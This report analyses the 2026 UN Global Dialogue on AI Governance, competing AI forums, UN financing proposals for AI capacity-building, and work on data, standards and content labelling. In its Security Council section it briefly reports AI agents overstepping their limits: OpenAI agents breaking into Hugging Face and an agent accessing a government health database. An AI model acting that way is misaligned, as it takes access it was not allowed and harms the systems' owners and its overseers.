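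In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers partly avoided this. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives three and a half hours to government plenaries and five to thematic discussions. However, the discussions ran two at a time. Those on safety and human rights were held at the same time on the second morning, so a country that sent one expert had to choose between them.

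#### What people asked for

The organisers received 1,532 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

This gap seems to be at least partly between governments and everyone else, rather than simply between poor and rich countries. Most governments belong to the Group of 77, and *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a survey of public opinion.

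#### Agreement and disagreement

The Co-Chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI has great promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
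3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

These are the Co-Chairs' own observations, which governments did not negotiate. Few governments would object to the first two, but agreement on the third is more doubtful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an international law blog analysis, compares the national statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law.

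Governments that didn't mention human rights don't necessarily oppose them, and Japan is hardly hostile to them. Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 in New York that year, mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself. A bloc of 134 countries probably leaves out whatever its members can't agree on. Still, the statements are weak evidence that governments' views are converging. The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes.

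The four areas of convergence do not include two things Guterres had asked for, common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them. The next day, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired a thematic session, recalled that he had stressed both, according to a United Nations transcript.

He also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, which the United Nations lists among the initiatives "announced or launched" in Geneva. Governments did not adopt the pledge there, and the session had no procedure for adopting anything. The G7, by contrast, had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online three weeks earlier, with commitments on AI-generated abuse material and age-appropriate chatbots.

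#### The American, European and Chinese statements

The United States sent a speaker to the Dialogue, although Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States". According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Six heads of state or government and dozens of ministers were on the guest list, so the choice of an adviser made it fairly clear that the United States gave the event low priority.

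Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, warned of "a race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological advances at any cost (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He said the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one, so the Panel had to be free of outside pressure. He added that recent developments in the most advanced AI showed the importance of sharing information quickly and preparing across borders. He set a modest standard for success, which was a clearer view of the opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together.

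According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on closing AI divides, the governments' top priority. In April, another Chinese ambassador, Li Song, had said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026). China has held this position since the Compact negotiations, while the US position has hardened.

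### One more forum, or a link between them?

The Dialogue joined a crowded field:

| Forum | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | 163 national delegations and over 1,000 organisations in 2026 | A summary by the Co-Chairs |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, with guests | A reporting framework for AI companies; a declaration on minors' online safety |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites (Britain, South Korea, France and India so far; Switzerland in 2027) | Non-binding declarations |
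| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners, with 24 signatories | A non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed in July 2026 | A founding agreement |

The last two are the newest, and each belongs to one of the two leading AI powers. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. China's premier had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization a few months earlier, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that all countries are welcome to join it (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). The United States also works directly with industry through voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

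At a Brookings meeting in July, experts were unimpressed by both organisations. They noted that the Chinese one had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Some also worried that the two would push countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

Some governments are avoiding that choice. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. In July, its president attended China's AI conference in Shanghai, where countries signed the agreement on the new organisation, as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* records. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue.

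According to the UN, the Dialogue should connect these efforts rather than compete with them. EJIL: Talk! similarly argues that countries can use the Dialogue to compare and contest their approaches, and to make them compatible where that is sensible. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, submitted a paper on how its work could fit in, including the G7's reporting framework and a catalogue of over 1,000 tools for making AI safer. One speaker at Brookings compared the role the UN could play to that of an orchestra conductor.

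The Dialogue has no authority over the other forums, so it can coordinate them only if they cooperate. The G7's leaders did not even mention their own reporting framework in their summit texts in June. The UN also has trouble coordinating its own work. On the Dialogue's second day, a UNESCO official said that only 87 of the UN system's 623 AI capacity-building initiatives involved more than one UN body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The day after the Dialogue closed, a new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and technology executives, and one of its founders is the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that helped organise the Dialogue.

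So far the Dialogue looks more like an additional forum than a link between the existing ones, though it has held only one session and a link would take time to build. But the duplication already burdens small countries, which need diplomats and experts for each of these meetings.

### Is a forum without binding power worth having?

The main argument for the Dialogue is that most countries have nowhere else to discuss AI governance on formally equal terms. Any UN member can attend, whereas countries outside the G7 need an invitation to its meetings. Several Brookings experts saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance. The Dialogue's lack of binding power arguably helps, because governments that aren't negotiating a text can speak more freely and have less reason to stay away. The current American government, for example, seems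 very unlikely to send even an adviser to treaty talks.

Critics reply that there has been enough talk. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, argue that researchers and civil society had documented most of these harms long before Geneva, and that action against the companies and governments responsible is still missing. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines", and to give regulators and civil society practical tools in the meantime.

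The critics are right that the Geneva summary changes nothing by itself, but the obligations they propose would need governments' agreement, and the countries with the largest AI companies could refuse. The practical tools, such as model rules for public purchasing or incident reporting, are more promising because any government could use them without others' permission.

Aneja and Gupta also object that the discussions barely touched on AI in war or domestic surveillance. The mandate excludes military AI, which explains the first omission. But the human rights theme clearly covers surveillance, which the mandate does not exclude, so that criticism is fair. They are less convincing when they blame the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good, because governments themselves put capacity-building first, and an organisation of governments could hardly have ignored that.

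### The Security Council takes up AI safety

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on the most advanced AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

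Shortly before the meeting, the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position.

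Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can bind states and is free to discuss military AI. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so the disagreement that weakens the Dialogue could block the Council. In July, the experts at Brookings doubted that the Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responses to AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, separate from the UN's processes.

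### New York and the high-level review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its Co-Chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, because Guterres, who proposed the Compact and promoted its AI bodies, is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as coming at a critical moment for AI governance.

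Under Resolution 79/325, Williams and Cha must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which their predecessors did not have to do. They must take account of the Dialogue's summaries and of contributions from outside groups, but only governments take part in the talks. The resulting text is unlikely to be binding, but it would be the first on AI priorities that governments have negotiated through the Dialogue. The Co-Chairs can no longer leave out disagreements by writing the conclusions themselves.

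The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Compact, which the resolution places in the General Assembly's 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, the month the Center on International Cooperation gives for the review. Governments therefore have about four months to prepare after the May session in New York. Tanner and colleagues mistakenly write that the review coincides with the May session.

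At the review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Some Brookings experts thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The text could be read as allowing more, since the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no end date, although it chose venues only for 2026 and 2027. If governments agree on nothing at the review, supporters could argue that the meetings continue, but the third would still need a host and funding.

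## Funding for AI capacity, data governance, standards and labelling

Help for developing countries was the most expensive of the Compact's AI promises, and governments avoided saying how much it would cost. By December 2026, Guterres had proposed a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion, but no government or company seems to have publicly pledged money to it. The commitments on data, standards, labelling and coordination within the UN cost less and were easier to start.

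### How the fund became a set of options

The compact's April 2024 draft included a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. In the June draft, governments still asked the Secretary-General to establish a fund but named no sum. In the text adopted in September, they asked him only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund and complemented the UN's existing funds.

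Over the same months, governments removed other numerical targets that would have been expensive to meet. In June, they aimed for at least 80% of people to have basic digital skills and for broadband to cost less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40%. By September, they aimed for "maximum coverage" of these skills and prices "accessible to the widest section of the population". They kept a target of 50% more data for tracking the UN's development goals, but dropped the target of 50% more money for such data.

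The June draft of the Compact encouraged "public and private investment" in AI capacity, while the final text stresses investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy".

Developing countries wanted a fund because the market is unlikely to help those with the least. A country with unreliable electricity and few AI specialists can't offer investors much of a return, and it struggles to get loans. Many governments also haven't decided what they want from AI. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres wrote at the Compact's request.

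The EU saw a fund as one option among several, and the United States was wary of duplicating other work. There are decent reasons for caution. A new fund needs its own administration and competes with older funds for the same donors, and Guterres lists both problems in his paper. Under the June draft, he would also have set up the fund before anyone had promised to pay into it. But cost was presumably a reason too, since rich governments would have been the obvious first donors.

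### What Guterres proposed

The paper, dated 2 July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

This is a modest aim. A typical tier 1 country has a national strategy, basic computing power in its universities or ministries, and a few pilot projects in fields such as health and farming. It adapts other people's models and does not train large ones. Guterres calls the package of skills, computing power, data, models, strategy and international contacts a "minimum irreducible" capacity, and expects it to be similar in size in most countries.

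The paper gives no cost per country. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million. That could pay for training, a strategy and a small computing centre, though probably not for keeping the centre's chips up to date.

A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would run the fund, and independent experts would assess the proposals. It would close once it had met its goals. Guterres suggested several ways to raise money for it or alongside it:

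| Source | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Governments and foundations | They give grants, which would be the core of the fund |
| Technology platforms | A group of companies donates 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions |
| Digital asset exchanges | They donate a small amount per transaction |
| Development banks | They lend to countries alongside the fund's grants |
| AI development bonds | Investors pay now, and donor governments repay them over many years |
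| Debt relief | Creditors cancel debts if the country spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity |

Because the platform donations would take only a small share of each transaction, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one.

A bigger problem is that the paper's most impressive precedents depend on legally required payments. One is a compulsory charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Another is the vaccine bonds that finance Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Investors buy those bonds because donor governments have made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. In the Compact, governments asked only for voluntary options, so Guterres had to describe the platform contribution as a donation, not a tax. Any company could therefore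 leave the cost to its competitors.

The paper also relies on some weak evidence. In a box on the value of non-financial help, it states that over 87% of the graduates of a German training course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Individual officials don't implement national strategies, and the paper gives no comparison with countries that sent nobody on the course.

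#### Gifts from companies

Guterres wanted companies to give expertise and computing credits as well as money. He suggested they could charge only their costs, or less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". This makes donations more likely because the donor gets something back. But a poor country's first AI systems may then come from whichever company wants its business, and switching later can be expensive.

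Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* warns that any new financing scheme must prevent conflicts of interest. The paper includes some protection, since the fund's contributions and decisions would be public and companies should not have "undue preponderance" in its advisory group. Countries would also get help only if they asked for it. These rules are sensible but would do little for a government with only one offer of help.

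### What happened to the money

The *Objective 5.9* page on the United Nations' tracker for the Compact marks the financing commitment as "Completed" because Guterres submitted his paper. This is literally correct, since governments had asked for options and received them, and the Compact did not oblige them to choose one.

Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted eight weeks after the date of the paper, set up only the Panel and the Dialogue, not the fund. But the Assembly seems to have given the idea some support, since UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* describes Guterres as "encouraged by the General Assembly" when he called for a fund in New Delhi in February 2026.

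In that speech Guterres chose the top of his range. According to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), he said "Our target is $3 billion" and put that at less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion. The target was 30 times the sum in the April 2024 draft, which governments had already been unwilling to accept.

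Guterres raised expectations again on 1 July 2026, when he presented the Panel's first report and said he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity, according to the United Nations transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Governments had ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, which opened five days later. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in mid-July, at China's AI conference, Guterres was still promising recommendations for a fund "soon".

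By late November Guterres had proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He did so at a summit on AI safety that the UN held with the government of Barbados in Bridgetown. The promised proposal therefore appeared, at least in outline, about a month before he was due to leave office. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments had made much the same request in the Compact.

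#### A network of training centres

A cheaper idea has made more progress: the network of capacity-building centres that governments had left out of the Compact. Guterres revived it at the end of his financing paper by inviting countries to set up centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to the network, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

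The network probably got further because each country pays for its own centre, keeps control of it and gains some influence abroad. China, which sponsored the Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, is a natural member. But nominating a centre is only a first step, and a centre in a country that already has AI experts helps other countries mainly if it takes their students or shares its computers.

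Several UN agencies also have their own programmes. The UN Development Programme assesses countries' readiness for AI, UNESCO trains public officials, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners. Guterres thought these programmes needed more money and better coordination to have much effect.

### Who has the computing power

The fund would be very small compared with the gap it is meant to narrow. According to the Panel, UN members other than the United States and China together account for about 10% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Guterres pointed out in July that a third of humanity is still offline.

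In early 2025, an African AI summit resolved to create a $60 billion fund, 20 times Guterres's target, and the EU launched a plan for €200 billion of investment. Guterres warned that several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund were raised and covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

For the poorest countries, he suggested a small amount of local computing power topped up with cloud services (computers rented over the internet). This is the cheapest way to start, but it leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, describes an awkward choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. It recommends "compute coalitions",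 in which countries pool their computers and expertise. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

Participants in Bridgetown similarly proposed that governments, companies and foundations pay for regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Pools seem better than 92 small national centres because the expensive chips would spend less time idle. They would also give members more control than a rented cloud service does. Members would still have to agree on which country hosts the chips and who uses them first.

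Computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem. CADE reports that the Co-Chairs, in their summary of the Geneva Dialogue, stressed that countries need to be able to develop, shape and govern AI as well as get access to it. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the Panel released a brief on capacity-building, which noted the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages to find where they are unsafe. Such tests need local speakers and some technical skill, but far less hardware than training a model. They are one of the few kinds of capacity-building that help with both development and safety.

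### Data governance

The June 2024 draft would have led to talks between governments on international arrangements for data, which could have included common standards for collecting, using and transferring data, and rules on liability. In the adopted text, governments instead ask the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group, which may recommend principles, ways to make national systems compatible, and options for safe data flows across borders. The list also includes "sharing the benefits of data" but no longer mentions liability.

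Both sides could accept a working group because governments that didn't want global data rules avoided a negotiation, and developing countries got the question of who profits from data onto the agenda. It also postponed the argument over cross-border data flows, which had been a point of dispute when governments rejected the July 2024 draft.

The Commission formed the group in 2025, with half of its 54 seats for governments and half for companies, civil society, universities and international organisations. This gives those organisations a much stronger position than they had in the negotiations on the Compact. Some countries see data as a national resource and others want it to move freely across borders, so the group has to decide how far to go towards common principles.

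Governments "encourage" the group to report to the General Assembly by its 81st session, which runs until September 2027, so any recommendations could feed into the high-level review. Governments promise only further discussions after that.

### Standards

Technical standards are agreed methods for tasks such as testing a system for errors or documenting its training data. Companies usually choose whether to follow them, though laws and contracts can make them compulsory. In the Compact, governments call on standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights".

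The June draft named the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also promised government support for compatible "safety standards". The final text omits the partnership's name and replaces the promised support with "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding".

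The three bodies responded anyway, starting a shared database of AI standards in 2025 and holding an international summit on AI standards in Seoul that December. The database can help companies and regulators find existing standards, and is close to the standards exchange that the Advisory Body had wanted, but it doesn't settle which standard to use when two conflict. The three bodies were already cooperating before the Compact, so it is hard to tell how much of this they would have done without it.

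At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks countries could achieve this with shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These are mostly technical tasks, which governments can work on even when they distrust each other.

In Bridgetown, Guterres went further and called on governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. He wanted the framework within a year. He was still asking for common approaches to testing in November 2026, which suggests that cooperation on standards has not yet produced what he thinks governments need.

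### Labelling AI-made content

The Compact's passage on AI-made content is in its third objective, on online safety and human rights, and not in the objective on AI. Governments call on technology companies to "continue to develop solutions" to the harms of such content and to tell the public what they are doing. They list several methods:

- labels, which tell people that AI made an image, video or text
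- watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content that software can detect
- certificates of authenticity, which record where a file came from
- safeguards that developers build into a model during training

Companies have to do very little to meet the request. A company already working on watermarks in 2024 could comply by continuing that work. There is no penalty for ignoring the request, and governments set companies no deadline and gave no UN body the job of checking compliance.

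Binding labelling rules have come from national and regional law. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark such content so that machines can detect it. The EU adopted its law before the Compact existed, so the law did not result from the Compact. The ITU, ISO and IEC work together on standards for checking whether images, audio and video are authentic, which could help companies meet different countries' rules with the same tools.

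In August 2026, Chatham House was still recommending that groups of governments, researchers and AI companies agree on practical standards for watermarks and deepfake detection. Shared standards would be useful because a watermark that only its maker's software can read is little help to a newspaper or an election authority.

Some leaders want to use access to markets as leverage. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling their products. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the ability to cut off an AI model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". The same approach could make labelling compulsory wherever governments are willing to turn companies away, though neither leader was talking about labels. A small country would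 find this difficult alone, because a company can give up its market without much loss.

### The UN technology office and the 2025 review

A June 2024 draft would have committed governments to a "lean" office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology. In the final text, they only asked Guterres for a proposal covering staffing, resources and the renewal of the office's mandate. The General Assembly approved the office that December. In January 2025, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the smaller office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

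It coordinates the Panel's secretariat, helps organise the Dialogue and leads the UN's work on financing AI capacity. Yet it had only "a handful of posts secured" and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press, which called for clear and consistent rules for vetting donors. The concern is reasonable, since a company or government with a stake in AI rules could otherwise fund the staff who organise the talks about them.

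The United States had opposed a UN office on AI from the start, and other governments had been reluctant to let this one run the Panel's secretariat. Chatham House considers the office the best-placed body to coordinate across the UN and to balance governments, companies and civil society. The UN fairly clearly needs a coordinator, since few of its hundreds of AI training initiatives involve more than one agency. But an office that depends on donations will struggle to direct older agencies that have their own budgets and governing bodies.

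Some of those agencies were already following up an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Because the two overlapped heavily, governments used the Compact to invite the summit's 20-year review to work out how the older meetings could help. The General Assembly completed that review in December 2025 and asked UN agencies for a joint plan to carry out both sets of commitments.

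It also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The Forum came out of the Tunis meeting, and governments had renewed it for fixed periods, first for five years and then for ten. The June 2024 draft of the Compact invited the Forum to hold a yearly discussion of the agreement, but the final text left out the invitation. The Forum will no longer lapse if governments don't renew it, but it has long depended on donations, and in the Compact governments had offered it only "voluntary funding".
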